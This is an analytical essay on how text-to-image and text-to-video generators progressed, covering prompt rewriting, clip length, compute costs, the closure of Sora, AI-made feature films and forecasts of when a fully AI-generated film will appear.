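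### Progress in images or in language?

Much of the improvement seems to have come from language models. The clearest evidence comes from using a language model to rewrite the prompt while keeping the image generator the same. When Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their prompts, the share that FLUX.1-dev followed completely, as judged by people, rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. The same rewriting raised the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image only from 31.0% to 32.3%, as one would expect if its built-in language model already provided most of the benefit of rewriting.

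Rewriting prompts still helps newer generators when the prompts require reasoning. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement in 14.9% of gradable images, and in 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first.

Nearly every category improved, but by very different amounts. On prompts that require a calculation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model could work out numbers for the dice and write them into the prompt. On spatial and 3D reasoning, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A good description of a scene apparently doesn't help a generator that can't put things in the right place. The choice of rewriter also matters. A specialised model called PromptEnhancer left the overall score almost unchanged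 at 15.1.

Hu and colleagues also tested language models without an image generator, by asking them to write code that draws the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 for correctness this way, while the best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9. But an automatic judge found Astra's drawings less attractive, giving them an aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10, against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Correctness and appearance are evidently still separate skills, as they were in 2022.

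Part of the progress in image models was therefore progress in language models. Prompt-following in another modality could improve quickly once its generators use a strong language model, no matter how long ago the first generators appeared. The image results give less reason to expect object placement to improve as quickly, since rewriting didn't help with it.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued that failures of compositionality showed the need for a fundamentally new approach to AI, accepted that Alexander had won. But in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he rejected the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that success on five prompts was weak evidence of a general ability. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row, among them a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels,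 and it failed all four times. He also pointed out that the bet's prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples.

Alexander replied in his open thread that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. In Marcus's own tests, the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A reader of Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's examples from 2022 and got a correct stack of blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, but saw many errors in a picture meant to show a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch set to 3:20. These tests are informal, but they make it unlikely that memorised prompts explain the win.

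They don't answer the broader objection, which Alexander had partly conceded in his victory post. GPT-4o failed when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) presents a system roughly like this, which revises its own pictures. Its published examples include seven blue flowers and three glass cows, but these are selected successes, so they don't show how often the system works.

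Kamath and colleagues' test gives a better idea of how far the skill had come by late 2025. Their prompts contain three to ten elements, where an element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. Human raters found that the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of single elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Errors add up quickly. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would come out entirely correct, which is close to the actual figure. So the low score for whole prompts doesn't require a special limit on memory of the kind Alexander proposed. For the most complex prompts, however, the average over four recent models was close to zero. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, had managed 2.5% of whole prompts, so progress since the bet began had been large. It was still a long way from mastery. (The study did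 not include GPT-4o's image generator.)

More recent scores depend heavily on how hard the prompts are. Nano Banana Pro scores 92.7 on *UniGenBench++* (2025), a broad test of prompt-following, but 23.9 on the harder GenOlympiad. GPT-Image-1, the generator behind GPT-4o's winning pictures, scores 5.2 on GenOlympiad, and GPT-Image-2.5 scores almost three times that.

Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in large language models. The GenOlympiad results suggest he is on course to be right about the counterexamples. His explanation looks weaker, because a language model drawing with code made fewer of these errors than any dedicated image generator in the test.

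## Video clips: the closest test of the image record

Video should be the easiest kind of generative AI to forecast from progress in images. A clip is a sequence of images, many companies build both kinds of generator, and since 2022 developers have often built video models from image models. If the image record predicts progress in video poorly, there is little reason to trust it for 3D shapes or music.

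### What a clip adds to a picture

In a video clip, a person's face must stay the same when they turn away and back, a ball must fall at a believable speed, and a broken glass must stay broken. Recent generators also produce sound, so lips must match words and footsteps must be heard when the shoe lands.

A clip also contains far more data. A transformer processes a latent grid as a series of tokens, and its attention layers compare every token with every other one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table uses compression factors common in open video models such as Alibaba's Wan. The encoder shrinks each side of the frame by a factor of eight, and the transformer groups the result into patches of two by two cells. A 1280 by 720 pixel picture becomes 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second has 240 such pictures.

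| | Tokens | Comparisons per attention layer | Relative to one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 3,600 | 13 million | 1 |
| Ten-second clip, each frame compressed separately | 864,000 | 746 billion | 57,600 |
| Same clip, every four frames merged into one | 216,000 | 47 billion | 3,600 |
| Same clip, with separate attention for space and time | 216,000 | 0.79 billion | 61 |

Merging frames works because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so it should work least well for fast motion. In the last row, each token is compared only with tokens in its own frame, and then with tokens at the same position in other frames. This takes much less compute than full attention, but a moving object changes position, so the network can connect its appearances only indirectly. Many newer models therefore use full attention despite the extra compute.

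Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so total computation rises less steeply than the figures in the last column. The amount of computation is still the main obstacle to long, sharp clips. *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it in three ways. It removes most of the noise at low resolution before refining at high resolution. It also generates the clip in chunks with a fixed-size memory, so later chunks take no longer than earlier ones, and it uses fewer denoising steps after the first chunk. The fastest version ran 107.5 times as fast as the baseline, with some loss of quality.

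### How video inherited image quality

Jonathan Ho's 2020 paper made diffusion work well for images. In *Video Diffusion Models* (2022), he and his colleagues showed that nearly the same method could generate video. They changed the network to process a block of frames and found that training on images and video together helped.

Five months later, Singer, Polyak and colleagues at Meta (2022) started from an image generator in *Make-A-Video*. They argued that captioned videos were harder to collect in large numbers than captioned pictures, and that training from scratch would waste what image models had already learned. Their model learned what things look like and what people call them from 2.3 billion captioned pictures, then learned motion from about 20 million uncaptioned videos.

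To do this, they added a time layer after each existing layer of the image network. The existing layers handled one frame at a time, and the time layers passed information between frames. The team set each time layer to pass on its input unchanged at first, so before any training on video, the network would turn a prompt into 16 unrelated pictures, each matching the words well. Training on video then adjusted old and new layers together until the 16 pictures formed a sequence. This training began with frames close together in time, which contain little motion, and moved on to frames further apart.

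These frames measured 64 by 64 pixels. Another network filled in four frames between each pair, which gave 76 in total, and two more networks enlarged them to 768 by 768. The first of these two worked across several frames so that the detail it added would not flicker. The second had to enlarge each frame separately because memory was limited and high-resolution video was scarce, so the team gave every frame the same starting noise to keep the details similar.

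A video model built from an image model can draw a convincing fox before it has learned how a fox runs, so the individual frames in its clips should be more realistic than the motion.

Ratings by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, mostly fit that expectation. For *Seedance 2.0* (2026), evaluators scored clips from six generators on a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as usable. ByteDance's own Seedance 1.5 had usable appearance in 97% of clips but usable motion in only 47%. For Kling 2.6, the figures were 91% and 71%. Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1 had smaller gaps in the same direction. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro had no such gap, at 63% and 65%, and neither did Seedance 2.0, at 96% and 98%. ByteDance designed the test and had a product to promote, so its own model's lead needs outside confirmation. But it had less reason to exaggerate the gap between appearance and motion in its competitors'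 clips.

### From three seconds to thirty

Make-A-Video's 76 frames last about three seconds at 24 frames a second. In October 2022 Google presented two systems, one stronger on resolution and the other on length. Imagen Video, a chain of diffusion models, made 5.3-second clips at 1280 by 768 pixels. Phenaki generated compressed video tokens from a series of prompts and could produce stories of more than two minutes, but only at 128 by 128 pixels and with figures that kept changing shape.

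OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute. Sora is a diffusion transformer, like the image model DiT, but its patches extend through time as well as space. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the original Sora as "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. OpenAI credited larger-scale training with simple abilities such as object permanence, meaning that objects continue to exist while hidden from view. When subscribers got access in December 2024, clips were limited to about 20 seconds. The news agency AFP gave the limit as 22 seconds and reported that early reviewers found the realism inconsistent.

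Four months later, the French technology site Numerama tried about twenty prompts on Google's Veo 2, which made silent eight-second clips at 720p (1280 by 720 pixels). Numerama's *On a généré 10 vidéos avec Google Gemini* judged four or five of the results fairly convincing. In May 2025, Veo 3 added speech, sound effects and background noise to clips of the same length. Sora 2 followed in September with synchronised dialogue.

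Developers could add sound quickly partly because it takes up little data. Ten seconds of stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second is 960,000 numbers, while the pictures at 720p are 664 million. Keeping the sound in time with the pictures is harder. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a single network that generates both together, built on MMDiT, a transformer design that came from image generation. Seedance 2.0 still made lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers.

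In 2026 more developers caught up. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance released in China in February, makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at up to 720p and accepts pictures, video and sound as references. In August the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of H3, which makes 15-second clips with stereo sound at up to 2K resolution, according to Yicai's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* adds that MiniMax kept the 2K module closed, so people who run H3 on their own machines get at most 768p. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips, on the same day as H3.

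Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its FLUX image models, also moved into video. The company trained FLUX 3 on images, video and audio together, according to The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long*. This differs from adding time layers to a finished image model. Google's Gemini Omni, launched in May 2026, lets users edit a clip through conversation. Version 1.2 Flash followed in November.

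| Date | System | Largest frame | Longest single clip | Sound | Price per second | Arena rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | Make-A-Video | 768 × 768 | 3 s | no | not sold | |
| Oct 2022 | Imagen Video | 1280 × 768 | 5 s | no | not sold | |
| Dec 2024 | Sora | 1080p | about 20 s | no | subscription | |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 1080p | 8 s | yes | $0.75 (July 2025) | 1371 (Veo 3.1) |
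| Sept 2025 | Sora 2 Pro | 1080p | 25 s | yes | subscription | 1364 |
| Feb 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 720p | 15 s | yes | | 1450 |
| Aug 2026 | MiniMax H3 | 2K | 15 s | yes | open weights | |
| Aug 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | | 30 s | yes | | |
| 2026 | FLUX 3 Video | 1080p | 20 s | yes | $0.17 (HD), $0.29 (Full HD) | |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 720p, upscaled to 4K | 15 s | yes | $0.07 (720p) | |

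### Fast and slow dimensions

Sound changed fastest. No major generator offered it at the start of 2025, but by November 2026 Sutter (2026) called it "table stakes" in *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*.

Prices also fell quickly. In the summer of 2025, Google charged developers $0.75 a second for Veo 3 with sound and $0.40 for a faster version, Veo 3 Fast. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the closest current equivalent of Veo 3 Fast, costs $0.07 a second, according to Mediasat. That is over 80% less after about 15 months, and the price fell 30% from the previous version's between late August and early November 2026. The newer model is probably better too, so the fall for constant quality would be larger. Comparing prices from different companies can mislead, however. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* lists full-quality FLUX 3 clips at $0.17 to $0.29 a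 second, two to four times Google's current price.

Prices also rise less steeply with resolution than the computation for full attention would. Full HD has 2.25 times as many pixels as HD, so full attention would make about five times as many comparisons, but Black Forest Labs charges 1.7 times as much. Google's 360p mode has a quarter of the pixels of 720p and costs a third as much, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. Either the companies avoid most of the quadratic growth in computation or their margins are smaller at higher resolutions.

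Realism is harder to measure because nobody has run the same test every year. In ByteDance's test, the share of clips with usable motion doubled between Seedance 1.5 and 2.0, which came out about two months apart. The new model also led in blind votes on Arena in April 2026, which the paper *Seedance 2.0* reports too, but by less than ByteDance's scores suggest. It was 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1, so it should win about 61% of votes between the two. Seedance 2.0's clips were only 720p. Veo 3.1 scored 1371 at 1080p and 1369 at its standard setting, so resolution has apparently stopped mattering much to these voters.

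Experienced testers also noticed progress. In PetaPixel's *Google's New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* (2026), Allison Johnson of The Verge says the best Omni clips were much more consistent than those she got from Veo five months earlier. Even so, her child's toy suddenly faced a different way mid-skydive.

Google concedes that Omni 1.2 Flash still struggles with fast sports, rapid script changes and complex physics, and both Mediasat and GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) report these weaknesses. Compression in time may contribute to the trouble with sports, since it discards the small differences between frames that fast movement depends on. But not every model is weakest at sports. In clips made from a starting picture, ByteDance's evaluators gave Seedance 2.0's motion 3.73 out of 5 for sports and only 2.87 for everyday physical reactions. The paper reporting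 these scores concludes that every model tested still has trouble keeping motion stable in physical scenes.

Clip length has improved much more slowly, at least at the frontier. The longest single clip from a public tool was about 20 seconds in December 2024, 25 in September 2025 and 30 in August 2026, a gain of 50% in 20 months. Sutter gives 15 to 30 seconds as the usual range in November 2026, so some leading models still make shorter clips than the first Sora did.

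As with images, the result depends on the starting point, and Sora's clips were unusually long for their time. Google's clip length nearly doubled in 19 months, from 8 seconds with Veo 2 to 15 with Omni 1.2, while ByteDance's doubled from 15 to 30 seconds in six months. Clip length may therefore have started to grow faster in 2026, although six months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

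The computation required is a likely reason for the slow start, because under full attention a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Commercial demand probably matters too. Google promotes 15 seconds as enough for a whole advertisement, and developers could use efficiency gains to add sound or lower prices rather than lengthen clips.

Users who need longer videos can join clips together. According to DataNorth's *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output*, Gemini Omni 1.1 could extend a video in ten-second steps to a total of 40 seconds, using at most the previous ten seconds as context for each step. If a character had left the picture 15 seconds before a step began, the model would have no footage of her coat to work from. A 40-second video made in steps is therefore a lesser achievement than a single 40-second clip, and a record of clip length should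 list the two separately.

### How far video runs behind images

Some events have a close counterpart in both modalities, so their dates give an estimate of the lag.

| Milestone | Images | Video | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks that generate from text | 2016 | 2017 | about 1 year |
| Diffusion shown to work well | June 2020 | April 2022 | 22 months |
| OpenAI announces a striking general generator | DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Sora, February 2024 | 22 months |
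| Google offers editing by conversation | Nano Banana, August 2025 | Gemini Omni, May 2026 | 9 months |

The first row uses dates from Singer and colleagues' history of the field. The match is loose, because early text-to-video systems mostly produced moving digits or a few human actions. The comparison in the last row comes from Google DeepMind, which asked people to think of Omni as Nano Banana for video, according to Xataka's *La ambición de Google con la IA es altísima*. The lag in that row would be about 14 months if counted from March 2025, when OpenAI and Google first put image generation inside their language models.

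A forecaster in April 2022 could have added the 22 months between the two diffusion papers to the date of DALL·E 2 and correctly predicted the month of Sora's preview, February 2024. The same method applied to Nano Banana gives June 2027, which is 13 months too late, so these two results don't support a fixed lag.

The lag may have shortened because developers now plan for several modalities from the start. Google built Omni on Gemini, a language model that already handled images and sound, so it did not have to wait for another group to publish a method it could adapt. The comparison uses only four milestones, though, so the choice of milestones could explain the shorter lag just as well.

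Release dates also depend on more than technical ability. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone in September 2022 and Sora to subscribers in December 2024, which makes the lag 26 months instead of 22. According to *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google held back speech editing in videos when it launched Omni, while it worked out how to offer the feature responsibly.

All four milestones mark the arrival of a method or product. A lag in quality is harder to measure. In One Useful Thing's otter series, images became photorealistic in 2023. For video, one rough marker is a fake clip of Johnson made with Omni, which fooled her husband in May 2026, according to PetaPixel. That suggests a lag of three years at most, and probably less, because earlier generators may well have fooled people too. Neither marker shows how often a generator succeeds, which matters more for practical use than its best result.

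### The two-minute question

In September 2019 Metaculus opened the question *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video*, which required a resolution of at least 256 by 256 pixels. When it closed at the end of 2021, the median prediction of its 74 forecasters was 29 January 2023. The middle half of the distribution ran from June 2022 to 31 December 2023, so the community put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 75%.

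Make-A-Video exceeded the required resolution in September 2022, four months before the median date. Phenaki reached the required length by October 2022, but its clips had half the required width and height and lacked the required realism. At the end of 2023, most text-to-video models still made clips of only a few seconds.

After that, the answer depends on what counts as producing a video:

- **A developer's claim.** Kuaishou announced in June 2024 that Kling could make two-minute videos at 1080p, although its public tool made much shorter clips. This would be about 16 months after the median.
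- **A video extended in steps.** In October 2025 Google let developers extend Veo 3.1's clips to 148 seconds, seven seconds at a time. This would be 33 months after the median, if the whole video stayed realistic.
- **A single clip from a public tool.** With 30 seconds as the longest in November 2026, this had still not happened almost four years after the median date.

After the question closed, Metaculus still listed it as unresolved. On any of these readings, the forecast date was too early, and the 75% probability of success by the end of 2023 has a Brier score of 0.56. Metaculus does not show why people chose their dates, so we cannot tell whether they were extrapolating from images. If they were, the image record could have helped them predict visual resolution and realism, but not two minutes of continuity. Forecasts of feature-length films depend even more on continuity.

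### What the end of Sora says about pace

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end of developer access. Disney, which had agreed to license characters to Sora, referred to OpenAI's decision to "exit the video generation business" (Associated Press, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*).

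OpenAI shut down Sora mainly for economic reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when OpenAI was short of it and wanted to focus on business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, put the losses at roughly $1 million a day. Daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half. In-app purchases came to an estimated $2.1 million in total, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. That would cover about two days of losses, although most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

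This is good evidence that OpenAI could not run a mass-market video app profitably at 2026 costs, but not that video technology had stalled, since H3, Seedance 2.5 and Omni 1.2 all came out in the following eight months. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI had fallen far behind. Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' list around the time of the announcement, but on 8 April it was fourth on Arena's, practically level with Google's best model.

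OpenAI's exit could still slow later progress. The Sora team had proposed another video model, and OpenAI decided not to fund it. Other companies may face the same problem. Image generators improved rapidly partly because users could generate several pictures and pick the best with little expense or time, and this is harder with video. Four ten-second clips from Omni 1.2 cost $2.80 and take 40 seconds to watch, while four pictures from the top-rated image generator cost 84 cents and can be compared at a glance. An unreliable video generator is therefore harder to sell than an unreliable image generator was in 2022, and anyone who forecasts that video will improve as fast as images did is assuming that someone will keep funding the development anyway.

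## Feature films: forecasts made from short clips

In November 2022, when Google's sharpest generated clips lasted about five seconds, the blogger behind Nintil considered whether AI would make a Hollywood-quality film by 2026. He preferred to judge each aspect of quality separately, whereas some people, he wrote, extrapolated from the progress between the small generated faces of five years earlier and current pictures. Textures had improved a lot, so he expected them to keep improving. Generators were much worse at keeping objects stable over time (a swimming bear's eyes appeared and disappeared), and he expected only a little progress there.

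He offered to bet up to $5,000 at even odds that no such film would exist by 2026. The film had to last at least an hour and come from a prompt, with only light editing. It also had to reach cinemas or a large streaming site and score above 60% on Metacritic or 3.5 on Letterboxd, both film-rating sites. He thought his chance of losing was below 5%, while the odds on a prediction market implied a 32% chance of Hollywood-level films.

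Several feature films with entirely generated pictures came out in 2026, but the best-known ones needed far more human work than the terms of his forecast allow. His forecast was right, with a Brier score of at most 0.0025, compared with 0.10 for the market. The result is weaker evidence for his reasoning, because in the same essay he bet that AI would not write a complex program from a specification by 2026. He cancelled that bet in March 2025 because he thought models could do it already or would soon.

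### What 172,800 frames require

His main argument was arithmetical. Two hours at 24 frames a second is 172,800 frames. If each frame is good with probability $r$, independently of the others, a 90% chance that all of them are good requires

$$r = 0.9^{1/172{,}800} \approx 0.9999994$$

That allows one bad frame in about 1.6 million, or one bad frame every nine or ten films. Judging from the pictures he had seen, he thought generators were nowhere near that reliable.

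He pointed out two problems that considerably weaken his argument: frames are not random draws, and a film-maker can tolerate a few bad frames or try again.

A video generator usually produces the frames of a clip together, so the frames tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, every clip is entirely good or entirely bad. A two-hour film made of eight-second clips has 900 of them. For a 90% chance that all 900 are good, each clip must have a probability of $0.9^{1/900}$, or about 0.99988, of being good, which allows about one bad clip in 8,500. This is still a severe requirement, but the permitted failure rate is 192 times as high as in the frame calculation.

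Retries matter even more. If a share $p$ of clips is usable and someone can recognise the usable ones, each shot takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

| Usable clips | Average attempts per shot | Cost of two hours at $0.10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1 | $720 |
| 50% | 2 | $1,440 |
| 12.5% | 8 | $5,760 |
| 1% | 100 | $72,000 |

A generator that fails seven times in eight could therefore supply a two-hour film for less than $6,000. Generating extra clips and keeping only the good ones makes up for low reliability at a higher cost, which can fall with cheaper computation as well as better models.

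The terms of the bet also allowed a person to generate four versions of each ten-minute stretch and keep the best. A 90% chance of getting twelve stretches in a row right then requires a generator that gets a single version right about 69% of the time. This sounds much easier than getting each frame right with a probability of 0.9999994, but ten minutes of film must also contain a story that makes sense, and counting good frames doesn't measure that.

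### A film directed by language models

In July 2026 a hobbyist with a small YouTube channel tried to have language models make a whole film from William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard, the code and the prompts, ran the video generators for hours at a time and coordinated eleven other models. Google's Nano Banana 2 drew the starting frames, Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the clips, and Suno composed the music. Gemini Omni Flash made standalone clips, and two versions of Veo 3.1 made the other clips.

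The finished film lasts almost 108 minutes. Its maker called it a failure, despite typically writing about 400 lines of corrections for the models after watching a cut.

Some of the failures came from planning. The first storyboard ran to 49 minutes, though the novel takes five hours to read aloud, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it without flagging a problem. Fable also put several actions and a line of dialogue into single eight-second shots, and Veo left some of them out. When Fable worked through the corrections, it fixed the most common kinds of error and stopped, so on the third or fifth viewing the maker found mistakes that had been on the list since the first.

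Other problems came from the video generators. Veo confused left and right, gave dialogue to the wrong character and turned the novel's "swine-things" into ordinary pigs. One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but often could not tell why anything was happening, and saw almost no continuity between shots. Another was amused by characters who admired a waterfall while facing away from it.

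The final cut contains 6,454 seconds of footage, and the maker discarded another 45,007. That gives

$$\frac{6{,}454 + 45{,}007}{6{,}454} \approx 8$$

seconds generated for every second kept. At Omni Flash's price of $0.10 a second at the time, the footage in the film would cost $645.40 and all of the footage $5,146.10. (The real bill would differ, because Veo made much of it at other prices.)

The retry formula assumes that every attempt at a shot has the same chance of success, but here shots that failed once were much more likely to fail again. Such differences raise the average number of attempts needed, and so the cost. Suppose half the shots succeed 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The easy shots take two attempts each and the hard ones 50, for an average of 26. Applying the formula to the average success rate, which is 26%, would give only about four. A film-maker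 can save money by rewriting the hard shots, but then the generator's weaknesses begin to determine the story.

### Higher standards cost more attempts

A professional production from the same year discarded far more of its footage. Higgsfield, which sells AI film-making tools, made the 95-minute action film *Hell Grind* for $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. According to Hindustan Times' *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations and used 253 shots. That is 64 generations per shot. At about 15 seconds each, the generations add up to roughly 67 hours of video for 25 minutes of film, or 160 seconds for every second used. Part of the excess was trimmed from clips that were used, since the average shot in the film lasts only six seconds.

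*Hell Grind* cost about $4,200 in computing per finished minute, nearly ninety times the $48 per minute for the hobbyist's film. The share of usable clips depends on who is judging them as well as on the model, so the gap doesn't mean that Higgsfield had worse generators. One member of its team recalled throwing away hundreds of videos because the hero's eye twitched wrongly or his jaw didn't clench.

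Either a person or an automatic reviewer has to judge the clips. Suppose one clip in eight is good, and an automatic reviewer accepts every good clip and only 2% of bad ones. About 12% of the accepted clips would still be bad, or about 110 in a film of 900 clips. Automatic selection therefore only moves the reliability problem from the generator to the reviewer. If a person reviews the clips instead, labour becomes a large part of the cost. The hobbyist's project produced more than 14 hours of footage for a film of under two hours.

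Selecting among generated clips also removes only the faults that are visible within a clip. A viewer can reject a clip in which a hand has six fingers, but generating new versions of it won't repair a plot in which the character had no reason to enter the room. A character who looks right in each shot may still behave like a different person from scene to scene. Selection can help with acting, because a director can choose the best of sixty attempts at an expression, but only if the generator sometimes produces a convincing one.

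Film-makers could instead generate ten whole films and keep the best. At the hobbyist's rate, generating them would cost about $51,000, and watching them would take 18 hours. This would help only if at least one of the ten had a good story.

### Long films arrived with people in charge

By the end of 2026, feature length was no longer the obstacle. The films below all have entirely generated pictures.

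| Film | Shown | Makers and time | Work that people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brainstare* | January 2026 | Experienced director | Script, direction |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026 | 15 people, two weeks | Story, choice of clips, editing |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Memories* | October 2026 | Professional team, two years | Script, part of the sound |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026 | 31 people, one year | Direction, voices, music |

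*Brainstare* used the most AI-generated material. Its producer announced in Dikenga Films' *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026) that AI had also made the performances, voices and music. Zack London, who directed *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, said in CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* that his team worked 60-hour weeks for a year rather than making the film from one prompt.

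According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, Higgsfield showed *Hell Grind* at an industry event in Cannes rather than in the festival's official programme. The film is still good evidence of progress in consistency. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* had seen mostly five-minute films at an AI festival a year earlier. He or she found that this one kept its characters consistent and its story coherent for 90 minutes. That is a bigger improvement in coherence than the "bit" the 2022 essay predicted, although people chose every shot.

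Acting has been a more persistent complaint. Audiences in China criticised *Sanxingdui* for its unnatural faces, uneven visual style and characters who couldn't convey believable emotion, according to Realtid's *AI-film släpptes på bio*. The film cost more than 10 million yuan, opened in 10,000 cinemas and took 1.9 million in its first month, though ticket sales are a poor measure of technical quality. The critic in Fortress of Solitude's *The World's First AI Feature Film Was Made In 14 Days*, who disliked the trailer for *Hell Grind*, made a similar complaint, arguing that AI films rely on demons and explosions because quiet conversations expose the weak performances.

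Rapid progress in AI tools can disrupt a long production, and so can the loss of a tool. The makers of *Sanxingdui* started again five times to keep up with new tools. Landymore reports in *OpenAI's Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles* that the animated film *Critterz* missed its planned May 2026 debut after OpenAI closed Sora, and that its producers then had to look for another AI partner. A short clip takes minutes to make, so its maker avoids both problems.

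In 2023 the director Joe Russo predicted that a fully AI-made film would appear within two years, as Landymore recalls. How close he came depends on what "fully AI-made" means. If generated pictures and sound are enough, *Brainstare* came less than a year late, but nobody has released a film of comparable standard that AI also wrote and directed.

### Why the odds fell while clips improved

Scott Alexander, who won the bet on image models, also set the best-known forecasting question about AI films. The question, Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*, is whether an AI will be able to make a high-quality film, roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, from a prompt such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, put the probability at 40% in February 2025, 38% that May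 and 26% by April 2026. The most recent value available is 32% on 10 June 2026, from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of Alexander's markets.

Generated video improved greatly between February 2025 and April 2026, so the fall looks odd. But the question has a fixed deadline. Suppose the ability to make such a film had the same chance of arriving in every month. A 40% chance over the 34.3 months to January 2028 is about 1.5% a month. If it hasn't arrived with $m$ months left, the remaining probability is

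$$P = 1 - 0.6^{\,m/34.3}$$

| Date | Months left | Probability from the formula | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 34.3 | 40% | 40% |
| May 2025 | 31.3 | 37% | 38% |
| April 2026 | 20.5 | 26% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 18.7 | 24% | 32% |

The passing of time could therefore explain the whole fall to April 2026. The close match is partly luck, because a constant monthly chance is not very realistic. Traders who expected steady progress would have thought success much more likely in 2027 than in 2025. They would have learned little from 2025 passing without such a film, and would have needed some other reason to sell.

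The closure of Sora in March 2026 gave them one, and several traders mentioned it in their comments. Better clips should raise the price only if they are better than traders already expected. Small price movements mean little. In April 2025, Manifold recorded a single bet of 2,500 in play money that moved the price from 39% to 37%.

Questions without a deadline avoid this effect. The median date in Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), which concerns popular streaming services, was 26 July 2029 in August 2025. Two months later it was 28 June 2029, with the middle half of the distribution running from January 2027 to July 2038. Forecasters expected a critically acclaimed film to take longer. The median in Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) was July 2030 in March 2025 and April 2031 in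 November 2025, although clips had improved over those eight months.

Traders also seem to have seen quality as a bigger obstacle than length. In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality* gave a 68% chance to a film at the level of *The Room*, a famously bad drama. The main question, about a film of the same length, was at 40% five months later.

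### Is length only a parameter?

Optimists have good technical reasons to expect longer clips. With full attention, two hours of video would need 720 times as many tokens as ten seconds and about 518,000 times as many comparisons. Generating a video in steps, as HiStream does, avoids this growth. In late 2025, Tianwei Yin, co-developer of CausVid, which also works in steps, expected generators to reach five minutes within a year and an hour not long after, according to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*. Public tools were still at 30 seconds in November 2026, so the five-minute forecast looks too early, at least for products.

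Other optimists think clips don't need to get longer. In May 2025 a trader on Manifold proposed a program in which a language model writes a synopsis, divides it into scenes and shots, and passes each shot to image and video generators, after which the program joins the results. The hobbyist's film, 14 months later, is close to a test of this proposal. It shows that such a system can reach feature length, but that joining good clips is not enough. The 2022 essay predicted roughly this route, with a hybrid of several systems producing a full film before any single model did.

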